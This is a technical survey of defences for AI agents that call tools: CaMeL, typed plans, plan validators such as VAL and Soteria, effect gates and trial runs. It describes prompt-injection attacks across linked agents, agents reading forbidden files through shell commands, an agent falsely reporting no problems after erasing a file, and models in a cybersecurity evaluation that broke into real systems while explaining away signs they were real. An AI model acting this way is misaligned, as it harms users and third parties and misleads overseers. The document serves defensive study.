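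Zhou and colleagues later ran CaMeL with four newer models on the benchmark's 21 Slack tasks, without attacks. Depending on the model, it completed 13 to 17 tasks with its policies off and 4 to 6 with them on. Their own system, Elba, completed 14 to 18 without policies and 8 to 10 with them, though it took about three times as long over the whole benchmark. They leave a standard set of policies for such comparisons to future work, so the gap between the two systems may partly reflect different policies.

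All four models resisted every attack even without policies, so these attacks no longer show whether a defence works. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated a model that always obeys the attacker by replacing its instructions with the attacker's text. Over 735 trials per model, Elba without policies resisted 425 to 621 attacks. With policies it resisted all 735, but it completed 294 to 351 tasks, compared with 494 to 558 without them.

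### Gaps that later work found in CaMeL

Labels that follow only data can miss information that a plan reveals by its choice of steps. Suppose a plan uploads one of two public files, depending on whether a private note contains the word "merger". Neither file has a private label, but anyone who sees which one arrives learns something about the note. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formalises this weakness and points out that CaMeL's strict mode, which it doesn't model, is meant to prevent this leak by also labelling what depends on a branch. Strict mode may have little effect on performance in practice, since Zhou and colleagues found almost no difference between CaMeL's scores in its two modes. A refusal can also leak information if an attacker can see the refused call's arguments, because they may depend on private text. Seeing only the tool's name is harmless in the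 case the paper analyses.

Protection can also fail when agents give each other work. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each with its own copy of CaMeL. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for information on job applicants, had it summarized, and told a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outsider. It couldn't affect the plans of the first two agents, which treated it as untrusted data. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which trusted the whole request as its user's words and added emailing the outsider to its plan.

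Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels and keeps the labels attached. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with each agent protected separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. Agents completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, though the drop was modest for the strongest models. The tests used no data policies, so these figures cover attacks that add or change steps, not attacks that change values.

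The design doesn't work for tasks whose steps are in untrusted text, such as when a user asks an agent to follow the instructions in an email. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) acknowledges that separating the two models offers no solution for such tasks. Elba can let a model read the email and then choose tools, but its policies may block the requested actions.

### What types settle

Type checking is fast. TACIT's compiler usually takes less than a second per program, and its result holds for every input and any number of loop iterations. Because the result has to hold for every input, it leaves out much that depends on particular values.

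| Question about the log plan | Do the types settle it? |
|---|---|
| Can it request any operation besides the four allowed? | Yes |
| Does a successful comparison come before each deletion? | Yes, if `compare` works correctly |
| Will it delete 40 files or 41? | No, because both loops have the same type |
| Does the archive still hold each copy when the original disappears? | No, because a Match records a past comparison |
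| Are these the logs that the manager meant? | No |

Ordinary types don't distinguish €10 from €10,000, because both are numbers. Some languages have types such as "a number no greater than 500", but checking them requires proving facts about values, which takes more work than matching type names.

The current state can cause trouble even in this short plan. If two logs are both named `access.log`, the second upload still replaces the copy of the first log, after the plan has already deleted the original. Every Match was correct when `compare` created it, so the plan passes the type check even though it loses the first log. A type can prevent this only if the tool behind it does, for example if `upload` refuses to replace an existing object.

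Finally, a correctly typed plan may not do what the manager intended. A planner that misunderstands "old logs" can write a correctly typed program that deletes the wrong month's logs. Narrower permissions would limit the damage, but they wouldn't prevent this mistake if they allowed deleting either month's logs.

### Shell commands and foreign code

Suppose the planner replaces the log plan with one call, `run("rm -r /srv/app/logs")`. The type checker can confirm that the argument is text, but it can't determine what the text will do when another program interprets it. As with any unaudited tool, the only safe type for `run` includes every effect permitted by the account it runs under.

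Matching a command's text against forbidden patterns is a poor substitute for a typed plan. Zhou and colleagues cite a March 2026 bug that made Claude Code check only the first of several joined commands against its list of forbidden ones. A filter for shell commands may also miss a command that starts Python and uses it to open a forbidden file.

TACIT lets a program run only the outside commands on an approved list. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that this makes its guarantee only as good as the list. One of the commands they suggest, `sbt`, builds Scala projects and runs code from the project's build files. If the planner can edit those files, it can make `sbt` do things that the typed program couldn't.

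Ordinary libraries have the same problem. Haskell has a function that hides effects from the type checker, so Zhou and colleagues restrict the planner to a subset of the language that excludes it. In TACIT, a programmer can mark a library as safe, and the compiler accepts this without checking. Each tool's type is also an effect model that someone had to write, so it can have the same gaps as any other.

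A company can keep most of the benefit by replacing general commands with narrow tools. If the log job needs compression, the company can replace `run` with a `compress` tool that accepts a Log and runs one fixed program. If some jobs need arbitrary commands, the company can run those commands in a sandbox and give `run` a type that lists everything the sandbox permits.

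## Verifying a branching plan before anything runs

Types can limit the operations a plan requests, but they don't show whether the archive still holds a copy of a log when the plan deletes the original. To find out, a checker has to track the state of the world through each step of the plan. Planning researchers have had programs that do this for more than twenty years.

### Replaying a fixed sequence

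In 1998 researchers proposed the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) as a common format for planning problems. Its core is the STRIPS notation of preconditions, add lists and delete lists. In *VAL*, Howey, Long and Fox (2004) describe a PDDL plan validator that they first built for a competition whose entrants produced several thousand plans.

VAL starts from the initial state S₀. At step i it tests whether the action's preconditions hold in Sᵢ, then removes the facts on the delete list and adds those on the add list to get Sᵢ₊₁. A plan is *executable* if every test passes, and *valid* if the final state also satisfies the goal. The table shows these steps for the log job with a single file a and `matched(a)` as an extra precondition of `delete`.

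| Step | Preconditions | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | exists(a) |
| upload(a, archive) | exists(a) | exists(a), stored(a, archive) |
| compare(a, archive) | exists(a), stored(a, archive) | exists(a), stored(a, archive), matched(a) |
| delete(a) | exists(a), matched(a) | stored(a, archive), matched(a) |

This plan is valid if the goal is for the file to be in the archive and not on the server. If the planner puts the deletion before the comparison, the replay stops at the deletion because `matched(a)` isn't yet in the state. When a plan fails, VAL also suggests how to repair it.

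VAL can check conditions that must hold throughout an action, such as a spacecraft's battery staying above a minimum charge. Such a condition can hold at the start and end of the action but fail in between. One condition in the paper is t⁴ − 3t + 1 > 0 for times t between 0 and 3. The expression is 1 at the start and 73 at the end, but −1 at t = 1. VAL therefore has to find where the expression crosses zero. This is hard for some functions, so Howey and colleagues restrict the kinds of change a plan may describe.

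### Bugs in the validator

A validator is part of the trusted base, so a bug that makes it accept incorrect plans is dangerous. *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions* (Abdulaziz and Lammich, 2018) reports such a bug in VAL, which confused facts that had the same letters in the same order but different spacing. If an action required `(P OA OB)`, VAL would accept `(P O AOB)` in its place, although the two facts are about different objects. The paper includes examples in which this led VAL to accept an incorrect plan. The standard competition problems had never exposed the bug, though VAL crashed on 111 of them.

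Abdulaziz and Lammich wrote a replacement for VAL in Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs. They defined a valid plan in 50 lines of logic, where VAL uses 224 lines of C++. They then wrote a faster program and proved that it accepts a plan exactly when the problem is well formed and the plan meets the definition. This program runs about as fast as VAL. A user still has to trust the 50 lines, Isabelle itself, and the unverified code that reads the input files and prints the verdict.

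### A plan whose type is its problem

The planner can also supply evidence that the plan is valid, as in proof-carrying code. *Proof-Carrying Plans*, by Schwaab, Komendantskaya and colleagues, uses Agda, a programming language whose types can express logical statements. A program whose type expresses a statement counts as a proof of that statement, so a type checker can check proofs.

Their main example has three blocks, a, b and c, on a table. The goal is to stack a on b and b on c. The planning problem becomes a type, written *initial facts ⇝ goal facts*, and the plan has to fit it:

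```
pick up b;  put b on c;  pick up a;  put a on b;  halt
```

For each action, the proof must show that every precondition is among the facts known so far. The action's effects then replace any facts they contradict, and the rest carry over. At `halt`, the proof must show that the goal facts are among those known.

These steps resemble VAL's replay, but VAL starts the plan from a single fully described state, in which any unlisted fact is false. Schwaab and colleagues prove more generally that a plan of the right type reaches its goal from every state that satisfies the initial facts, whatever else is true there. The theorem assumes that the routine behind each action changes the facts as described, so the proof, like the replay, depends on the effect model.

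Verification also depends on the effect descriptions being consistent. Schwaab and colleagues tried an action that makes "the hand is empty" both true and false. A plan that used it passed the type check and "reached" a contradictory goal. Adding this action to a system that assumes consistency makes a contradiction provable in Agda, and any statement follows from a contradiction. A single badly written tool description could therefore make every proof worthless, so they conclude that any practical version must enforce consistency.

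A follow-up with the same main title, *Proof-Carrying Plans* (2020), adds a program that reads a PDDL problem and a finished plan and generates the Agda proof. Agda will reject a bad proof, but the program also translates the problem into Agda, and if it drops a precondition, Agda will check the proof against the wrong problem.

### Why plans for real tools branch

In the replay table, `compare` always adds `matched(a)`. A real comparison can fail, for instance after a dropped connection, but a PDDL action of this kind can't have "either a match or no match" as its effect. If `compare` lists the match as an effect, the validator accepts a plan that deletes the original even when the comparison fails. If `compare` omits it, the precondition of `delete` never holds, and the validator rejects every plan that deletes the original. The plan therefore has to branch on the comparison's result, so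 that it deletes the original only after a match.

Much of what an agent needs to know is unavailable when it plans. An airline's agent can't tell whether a customer may cancel until it has looked up the booking. It could plan one step at a time, but then nobody could check the later steps in advance. He and colleagues designed their system, Soteria, so that its plans include decisions that depend on such lookups. A verifier can then examine every branch before the first call.

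### States, guards and what is known at each point

A Soteria plan is a directed graph. Its nodes are *states*, the stages of a procedure, and its edges are *transitions*, each of which performs at most one action, such as a tool call. A transition can have a *guard*, a condition on the data collected so far that must be true for the plan to take that transition. The plan ends in an accepting state if it finished the task, or in a halting state if it can't safely continue.

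A language model writes the plan in a small language made for the purpose. The paper's main example responds to a customer who wants to cancel a reservation. Among other rules, the airline allows cancellation only within 24 hours of booking, and only after a check that the passenger hasn't flown any part of the trip. The planner submits this:

```
LOOKUP         resv = Get-Resv(rid)               go to CHECK_AGE
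CHECK_AGE      hrs = Hours-Diff(resv.ts, time)    go to CHECK_RULES
CHECK_RULES    if hrs <= 24                       go to DO_CANCEL
               otherwise                          go to NOT_PERMITTED
DO_CANCEL      res = Cancel-Resv(rid, reason)     go to DONE

accepting: DONE        halting: NOT_PERMITTED
```

The verifier can't replay this plan as VAL would, because it doesn't know what the tools will return. Instead it computes a formula Σ(s) for each state s, which describes all the values that the plan's variables could have on arrival there. For a transition from s to s′ with guard g, the formula passed along is

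Σ(s) ∧ g ∧ (what the action guarantees about its result).

If several transitions lead to the same state, the verifier joins their formulas with "or".

| State | What the verifier knows on arrival |
|---|---|
| LOOKUP | `rid` is a valid reservation number, by the plan's own precondition |
| CHECK_AGE | Also, `resv` has the properties that `Get-Resv` guarantees |
| CHECK_RULES | Also, `hrs` has the properties that `Hours-Diff` guarantees |
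| DO_CANCEL | Also, `hrs` is at most 24 |
| NOT_PERMITTED | The same as at CHECK_RULES, and `hrs` is more than 24 |

A plan can also leave a decision to a language model if the plan states a condition that the answer must meet. For example, the model might choose a flight, on the condition that it has enough seats. The verifier assumes the answer will meet this condition, and the software tests the answer when the plan runs. If repeated answers fail the test, the plan halts.

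### The three checks

The verifier first checks each call against the tool's contract. The formula at the call's state and the guard must together imply the tool's precondition. For the cancellation, Σ(DO_CANCEL) must imply what `Cancel-Resv` requires of its arguments.

The *progress* check looks for places where the plan could get stuck. Every state before the end must be reachable for some values of the variables, and wherever the plan branches, each possible set of values must make at least one guard true. The example passes because `hrs` is always either at most 24 or more than 24. If the planner had written `hrs < 24` and `hrs > 24`, the verifier would reject the plan because it would stall for a booking made exactly 24 hours ago.

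To check the rules on order and data flow, the verifier adds records that exist only in the proof. A counter numbers the steps, and a log for each relevant tool records the step, arguments and result of every call. Another record tracks which tools' results contributed to each variable, so the verifier can check rules such as "a refund must depend on the booking". Each rule becomes a statement about these records that must be true at every accepting and halting state, whichever path the plan took.

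The example fails this last check. On the path to DONE, the log for `Cancel-Resv` has one entry, but the log for `No-Flown`, the tool that checks for flown flights, has none. The verifier therefore rejects the plan and reports the broken rule. A repaired plan must call `No-Flown` and branch on the result, cancelling only if it is "true".

The verifier examines complete paths, so it can also check the liveness rules that a monitor can't enforce call by call, such as a rule that the plan must read a file back after writing it.

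Soteria encodes all three checks for Dafny, a program verifier that passes the resulting formulas to an automatic solver. The checker's side searches for the proof, whereas in proof-carrying code the untrusted side finds it. The planner therefore doesn't have to produce proofs, but the trusted base includes Dafny and its solver. The solver may fail to reach an answer, so Soteria limits it to ten seconds per state. After a failed check, the planner receives the error message and tries again, up to eight times in the main experiments. If no attempt passes every check, Soteria goes ahead with the plan that passed the most and warns the agent about the rules it couldn't verify.

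### Limits of the plan model

Soteria rejects any plan that returns to an earlier state, so the planner can't write "repeat the upload until the copy matches". It would have to write out a fixed number of attempts. A separate instruction applies an operation to each item in a list, which would suit the 40 logs.

The contracts are also narrower than the effect models the log job needs. They relate a tool's arguments to the result it returns, and the formulas cover only the plan's variables, so the verifier has no record of what the bucket contains. If both logs are named `access.log`, a PDDL model that lists replacement as an effect of `upload` would show that the first copy is lost. In Soteria, both uploads return normally, both comparisons succeed and the plan passes. The company could add a rule that no two uploads use the same object name, but somebody would have to think of it. A full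 check of the log job would need to follow the whole state of the world on every path, but VAL follows it along only one path, and Soteria follows many paths but tracks only the data that the tools return.

*Sub-plans* can also hide information. A sub-plan is a reusable procedure, such as cancelling or refunding, with its own contract. The verifier checks it once, and a larger plan can then call it like a tool. This makes large plans much easier to verify, but the verifier uses only the sub-plan's contract when checking the larger plan. A limit on total spending across several sub-plans would therefore have to appear in their contracts, or the runtime monitor would have to enforce it.

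### What the agent does with the plan

In the experiments, Soteria gave the verified plan to a language model, the *executor*, as a flowchart. As results came in, the flowchart dropped branches that no longer applied, such as the branch for recent bookings when a booking was 26 hours old. The executor could still propose any tool call, but the monitor checked each one against the rules and blocked those that would break one. The flowchart then gave the executor another way to continue.

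The monitor also checks each result against the tool's contract. If a result breaks the contract, Soteria abandons the task because the proof relied on that contract, but by then the call has already had its effects.

Soteria also has a strict mode for high-stakes work, which allows only the calls in a fully verified plan. If a customer asks to cancel one booking and look up another, strict mode blocks the harmless lookup when the plan reaches the cancellation, though ordinary mode allows it.

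Even in strict mode, a dropped connection can lead to a double payment. If a payment call times out, the executor stays in the same state and may try again, but the verifier's log has only one payment for that state.

### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 50 airline tasks, 114 tasks for an online shop and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks that involve files and other software. They used four language models: GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They compared Soteria with the same agent without any guard and with three other guards. NeMo Guardrails used a language model to judge every call. AgentSpec, the rule language of Wang and colleagues, and Agent Behavioral Contracts checked calls against formal rules as the agent worked.

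A task counted as a success if the agent completed it without breaking a rule. These are the results for Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four models:

| | Airline | Shop | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard: tasks completed | 64.0% | 53.5% | 30.2% |
| No guard: completed without a violation | 52.0% | 46.5% | 11.6% |
| Best of the four alternatives: success | 56.0% | 46.5% | 11.6% |
| Soteria: success | 88.0% | 90.4% | 18.6% |
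| Cost per task, no guard | $0.32 | $0.37 | $0.97 |
| Cost per task, Soteria | $0.80 | $0.64 | $0.43 |

Soteria had the highest success rate for every model on every benchmark, by 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points. It also recorded no violations, but this score counts only breaches of rules that its own monitor enforces.

Part of the gain came from completing more tasks, which has little to do with safety. Without a guard, Opus often gathered everything it needed for a shop task and then passed the customer to a human. It made the expected change in only 57 percent of the tasks that called for one. With Soteria it always made the change, because the plan specified which change to make and when. An unverified plan might also have prevented many of these handoffs.

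On Toolathlon, Opus completed 13 of the 43 tasks without a guard and 8 with Soteria, while Haiku completed 7 without and 4 with. Only 5 of Opus's 13 unguarded completions and 2 of Haiku's 7 were free of violations, so both models still completed more tasks without violations when using Soteria. How much that matters depends on the rules. Many of the violations consisted of writing a file without first looking at the directory, or not reading it back afterwards. Some users would accept those omissions if it meant Opus finished five more tasks.

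Soteria's cost depends on how many plans the planner writes. In the airline and shop tasks, the planner writes a new plan after each customer message, and Soteria cost more than every alternative. With Gemini on the airline tasks, it cost almost seven times as much as the unguarded agent. A Toolathlon task needs only one plan, and avoiding wasted steps can save more than the plan costs to write.

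The main figures come from a single attempt at each task. He and colleagues repeated the airline tests five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing only three planning retries to save money. Soteria's average success rate was 50.8 percent and AgentSpec's was 48.0 percent, with overlapping confidence intervals. The tests therefore don't establish that Soteria completes more tasks than AgentSpec, a simpler monitor, with this model and retry limit, though AgentSpec still averaged 4.4 violations per run.

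### What verification contributed

To separate the effects of Soteria's parts, the researchers added them one at a time on the airline tasks.

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| Verification added | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| Sub-plans added | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
| Runtime monitor added | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

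Verification removed three violations for each model, a small change for single runs, and the monitor removed the rest. The monitor also accounts for most of Gemini's rise in success. The agent completed 62 percent of tasks both with and without the monitor, but without it, the agent broke rules to finish many of them.

The result for verification is weak because the proof covers only the call sequences that the plan permits. The verifier proves that every one of these sequences obeys the rules, so the agent's actual sequence obeys them if the plan permits it. If the executor skips a step or adds a call of its own, the actual sequence may be one that the plan doesn't permit, and the proof then doesn't show whether it obeys the rules.

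The remaining violations could also have come from plans that never passed verification. In a separate test with GPT-5.4-mini, however, 65 of the planner's 68 plans passed within the eight retries when it could use sub-plans. The agent with verified sub-plans and no monitor still committed 12 violations. Most of these probably came from departures from good plans, although He and colleagues don't count the departures directly.

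In the same test, sub-plans helped the planner. Without them, 38 of 60 plans passed, and 23.3 percent passed at the first attempt. With them, 48.5 percent passed at the first attempt, and the typical plan shrank from 11 states to 8. Large plans tended to break a rule in a way that required a redesign, so they kept failing on later attempts. Plans built from sub-plans mostly failed because of syntax errors, which the planner could correct from the error message.

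The ablation doesn't test an unverified plan with the monitor switched on, so it can't show how much verification adds when a monitor already blocks forbidden calls. Verification should help most where a monitor acts too late, for example if an agent makes a non-refundable payment before discovering that a rule forbids the next step. The airline tasks may include few such cases.

No conversation can change the log job halfway through, so the company has an easier option: an ordinary interpreter can carry out the verified plan, with no language model choosing the calls. If the interpreter works correctly, the actual sequence of calls is then always one that the plan permits.

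### When a language model translates the plan

Soteria's planner has to write in a formal language. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from plans in ordinary English and uses a language model to translate them for NuSMV, a *model checker*. A model checker takes a description of a system's states and transitions and searches for a run that violates a given property. If it finds one, it returns it as a counterexample.

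The language model turns each fact into a true-or-false variable and each action into a rule for updating the variables. Another variable, `stage`, makes the actions happen in order. The model writes the goal as F(goal), which means that the goal is true at some point. This formula is in *linear temporal logic*, a notation for statements about sequences of states.

The researchers tested this procedure on problems from PlanBench, a benchmark that includes both valid and invalid plans, and compared it with simply asking the language model whether each plan was valid.

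| Method | No verdict | Accuracy of the verdicts | Accepted plans that were valid | Valid plans accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with the model checker | 6.9% | 95.9% | 99.4% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5 alone | 0% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| GPT-4o with the model checker | 34.6% | 52.1% | 59.2% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o alone | 0% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 68.0% |

Adding the model checker, NuSMV, made both GPT-5 and GPT-4o less accurate. GPT-5 also took about three times as long. It rarely accepted an invalid plan with or without the checker, and its extra errors mostly came from rejecting valid plans, which is the safer kind of error. With GPT-4o, about four in ten of the plans NuSMV accepted were invalid, even though NuSMV is mature and deterministic.

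Ramani and colleagues argue that formal verification is still valuable because a language model's own judgement carries no formal guarantee. But verification checks a translation of the plan into a formal model, so its guarantee extends to the plan only if the translation is right. They found cases in which GPT-5's translation passed verification without fully reflecting the original plan. The trusted base therefore includes the translator and any text that could cause it to mistranslate. Because the translator is a language model that makes a new translation for each plan, checking its work would mean reviewing thousands of translations, which nobody will do, whereas a person can review an airline's rules once and reuse them for thousands of bookings.

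The property being checked can be wrong, as well as the plan. F(goal) is true if the goal holds at any moment, even if a later step undoes it. A plan that uploads a log, deletes the original and then deletes the archived copy satisfies "eventually, the archive holds the log and the server doesn't". VAL would reject this plan because it tests the goal in the final state.

If a planner writes directly in the checker's language, the plan doesn't need to be translated, but the program that runs must still be the one the checker verified. If the plan has to start in English, the company can discard the English after the model translates it and run only the verified version. A translation error may then produce a plan that does the wrong job, but the plan will still obey the rules if the rules and effect models are correct. If the agent acts on the English text instead, the verification doesn't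 apply to what it will do.

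## Making sure that what runs is what was checked

When a checker accepts a plan, nothing has happened yet. The acceptance protects the company only if four conditions hold while the job runs:

1. Every effect passes through the gate.
2. The gate runs each call with exactly the arguments that the checker examined.
3. The state at that moment still fits the state that the checker assumed.
4. The result of each call agrees with the manifest.

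The first three can prevent a forbidden effect. The fourth acts too late to stop the call that caused the effect, but it can stop later calls.

### Every effect has to pass through the gate

Schrock (2026), in *The Action Evidence Boundary for Consequential Agent Effects*, uses the term *effect boundary* for the last point at which a program can withhold a change. If a gate is placed earlier, an agent may be able to bypass it. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, and 77 involve this kind of bypass. The software around the agent applied its rules to its own tools for reading and writing files but not to shell commands, so an agent that couldn't read a file with the built-in tool could read it with `cat`. Because people chose which cases to publish, the reports are evidence of how this happens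 but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

The most dependable remedy is to control who holds the credentials. In the log job, only the gate's account should be able to delete logs or write to the bucket, and the planner should have no account on either system. Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, build their design around a single gate, the Effector, which holds every credential that can make a lasting change. When an agent works through a web browser, network requests are a good place for the gate. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes ceLLMate, a system that checks these requests instead of clicks and keystrokes, because any change on a website's server has to arrive as a request.

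A correctly placed gate can still act too late. Rashidi lists a flaw in versions of Claude Code before 1.0.111. When a user opened an untrusted project, the program could run the project's code before the user had said whether to trust it. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw.

Schrock's draft lets an operator claim complete mediation only if the protected system blocks every other significant route or puts an equivalent gate on it. The operator must also list the routes that bypass the gate, including emergency access and administrators' consoles. For the log job, the list would include an administrator's ability to log in to the server and delete files by hand.

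### Running the same arguments

One agent in Zhong and colleagues' reports tried to delete a file named `~`. The shell expands an unquoted `~` to the user's home directory, so the command deleted that directory. A checker that read the argument as a file name would have approved the call. The gate can avoid this by passing each argument as a separate value to a program that doesn't interpret it again.

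An argument's meaning can also change while its text stays the same. Schrock's examples include aliases, exchange rates, a provider's default settings and the newest version of a code branch. If `archive` is an alias and an administrator points it at a different bucket after the check, the approved call sends the logs to the wrong bucket.

The draft therefore requires the gate to write its own description of the action from facts it controls, without copying the planner's. The description must include every field that could change the action's consequences, and the gate must refuse the call if it can't determine even one of them. The gate then freezes the description, and no later component may rebuild the action from the original request. In the log job, the gate would replace `archive` with the provider's permanent identifier for the bucket and each path with its real location on disk.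 The gate runs the action with the same values the checker examined.

### When the state changes after the check

A call with the right arguments can still do harm if the world changes between the check and the call. Security researchers call this gap *time of check to time of use*. In the log job, a change during this gap could cause one of the 40 files to be destroyed.

| Time | What happens | Version on the server | Version in the archive |
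|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | The planner uploads `app-07.log` | A | A |
| 02:01 | The comparison returns "match" | A | A |
| 02:03 | An administrator's script rewrites the file to correct its timestamps | B | A |
| 02:05 | The planner deletes the original | None | A |

Version B is gone. The web service had closed this log, so limiting the job to closed logs doesn't help. A proof that took a long time to find may likewise describe a state that no longer exists.

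Making the deletion conditional fixes this. The gate passes the hash of the archived copy to the deletion tool, which removes the file only if its contents still have that hash. At 02:05 the hashes of A and B differ, so the tool leaves the file in place and reports the change.

A tool that first computes the hash and then deletes the file has only narrowed the gap, since another program can write to the file between the two steps. Closing it takes more care:

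```
delete_if_unchanged(path, expected_hash)
  1  move the file to a directory that only the gate can open
  2  confirm that no program still has the file open
  3  compute its hash
  4  if the hash equals expected_hash, delete the file;
     otherwise move it back, unless a new file has taken its name
```

On a Unix-like system, moving a file within one disk happens in a single operation. Once the file has moved, no other program can open it by its old path, and step 2 catches any program that opened it earlier.

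The archived copy must also still exist when the original is deleted, but no single operation covers both the company's disk and another firm's storage service. Some services can lock an object against deletion for a set period, so the gate can lock the copy, check its hash and only then delete the original. HTTP, the web's basic protocol, also lets a client ask a server to store an object only if none has that name yet. If the storage service supports this, a second `access.log` can't replace the first, whatever other programs do in the meantime.

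The same protection is harder to get by changing the planner's behaviour. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) built a benchmark of 66 realistic tasks to measure this weakness in agents. Rewriting prompts, monitoring the state for changes and fusing tools, all combined, reduced the rate of such vulnerabilities in the agents' runs only from 12 to 8 percent.

### Testing a call against the live workspace

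The gate can also test a call's assumptions just before running it. Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, present a program that does this for coding agents. The command `python reproduce.py`, for example, assumes that the file exists in the current directory. StateMirror extracts a set of such assumptions φ(a) from the proposed action a. It then tests each assumption p against the current state s, using read-only checks of the files, installed packages and tool definitions. The false assumptions form the set

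H(a, s) = { p ∈ φ(a) : p is false in s }.

If the set isn't empty, the agent receives a warning that identifies the mismatch. Of 4,398 recorded runs of one coding agent, 43.9 percent contained at least one such mistake, a call that relied on something false.

On 2,508 calls that experts had labelled, StateMirror found 72.2 percent of the bad calls, and 94.0 percent of its warnings were correct. Its median check took 1.5 milliseconds, and its slowest took almost 12 seconds. The best of three language models given the same job found 53.5 percent of the bad calls, 69.4 percent of its warnings were correct, and its median check took about 18 seconds. StateMirror's warnings were similarly accurate in live use, where it flagged 50 of 3,829 calls and 46 of those 50 failed. In a test on 79 tasks, letting StateMirror block bad calls cut the agent's time by 15.8 percent and its token use by 11.8 percent.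 The agent solved 48 tasks with or without the blocking.

These results are about efficiency. Most of the calls that StateMirror blocks would have ended in an error message, so it lets a call through when a test is inconclusive. A gate that protects files from deletion should block the call instead. StateMirror also wouldn't have detected the rewritten log, because it tests whether a file exists, not whether its contents have changed since they were checked.

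The method could still suit a safety gate, because 288 of StateMirror's 390 misses came from the extraction stage, before any test of the workspace. A gate with tool contracts can skip that stage, because the contracts already list the assumptions as preconditions. It can test each one with the same kind of quick, read-only check and refuse the call if the result is unclear.

### A false assumption about the environment

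Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what happened when an assumption so basic that nobody thought to test it was wrong. Anthropic gives its models practice targets to measure how well they can break into computers. In July 2026 it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that provided the environment.

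The premise that the machine couldn't reach the internet was false. If it had been true, every system a model found would have been part of the exercise, and breaking into it would have harmed nobody. One model noted early on that its next step would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then explained away the evidence that it was on the real internet, and even took the 2026 date on the systems as a sign that somebody had staged them.

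The false premise doesn't fully explain the incidents, because in four of the runs another model recognised that its target was real and carried on. A third model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

A formal checker would have done no better with the same premise. If its effect model contained the frame clause "nothing outside the practice network changes", it could have proved every one of these calls harmless. Anthropic names two precautions that would have helped reveal the problem sooner, neither of which depends on the AI model's reasoning: validating every path to the internet before the tests began, and monitoring the logs in real time.

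The log job depends on a similar premise if the company relies on a network filter to limit the upload tool to one address. Before each run, the gate can try to connect to another address from the tool's machine. If the connection succeeds, the premise is false and the job shouldn't start. If it fails, the gate has tested only that one route, so someone still has to review the filter's settings.

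### Comparing the result with the manifest

After each call, the gate can compare the actual changes with the changes predicted in the manifest. After an upload, it gets the new object's size and hash from the storage service and checks that no other object has changed. After a deletion, it lists the directory and confirms that only the named file has gone. It must allow for changes by other programs, since a new log opened by the web service isn't a violation.

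The gate should make these observations itself. In 68 percent of Zhong and colleagues' reports where the agent's reaction is known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. One agent had just erased a file when it claimed that no problems had occurred.

If a result falls outside the effect model, the model is wrong, and so is the basis for every other approval that relied on it. Soteria's monitor then abandons the task, and the company should also suspend other jobs that use the same tool. To limit the damage from the first such result, the gate could take one unimportant log through all its steps and examine the result before starting on the other 39. Then, if the model is wrong in a way that affects every call, the company loses at most one file.

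### Trial runs and previews

When nobody has a good effect model, a system can produce a manifest by observing a trial run. Several kinds of software already offer trial runs. The command-line program `try` runs a shell command on top of a temporary layer, called an overlay, and lists the files the command added, changed or removed. The user then decides whether to apply those changes to the real disk. Terraform, which sets up servers and storage from a written configuration, has a `plan` command that lists what it would create, change or destroy. In a database, a program can make changes inside a transaction, inspect them, and then commit them or roll them back.

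| Preview | Where the list of effects comes from | How the real run can differ | What the preview doesn't hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| File overlay | The command runs and writes to the temporary layer | Somebody may have changed the files underneath in the meantime | Data that the command sends over the network |
| Terraform plan | The program compares the configuration with its information about what exists | The provider may refuse a request, and some values are unknown until the change happens | The queries that it sends to the provider |
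| Database transaction | The statements run, but other users don't normally see the results | The commit may fail because of a conflict with another user's change | Anything that the program does outside the database |

With an overlay or a transaction, the user can apply the exact changes the checker examined. A dry run followed by a real run gives a weaker guarantee, because the real run may read different data, receive different replies or start at a different time. Terraform can save a plan and apply it later, and it refuses to do so if its own record of the infrastructure has changed since. This check doesn't detect changes that an administrator makes directly with the provider, because they don't alter that record.

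Zhong and colleagues built a file system for agents, YoloFS, around this idea. It holds an agent's changes until the user commits them, and takes snapshots that show the agent what each command changed. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In eight, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, it mistook the damage for part of the job, but the user could still reject the changes. Eleven tasks are too few to estimate how often agents would catch such damage in ordinary work. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99 percent of the time, the same as without YoloFS, and needed the user's attention less often.

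In the YoloFS paper's example, an agent runs an ordinary build command, and a compromised software library secretly changes the user's shell settings and reads a private key. The user can see the new settings in the staged changes and reject them. Reading the key changes no file, so it doesn't appear there, and if the library has sent the key to someone, rejecting the changes doesn't undo that. YoloFS therefore also controls access to sensitive files before a command can read them.

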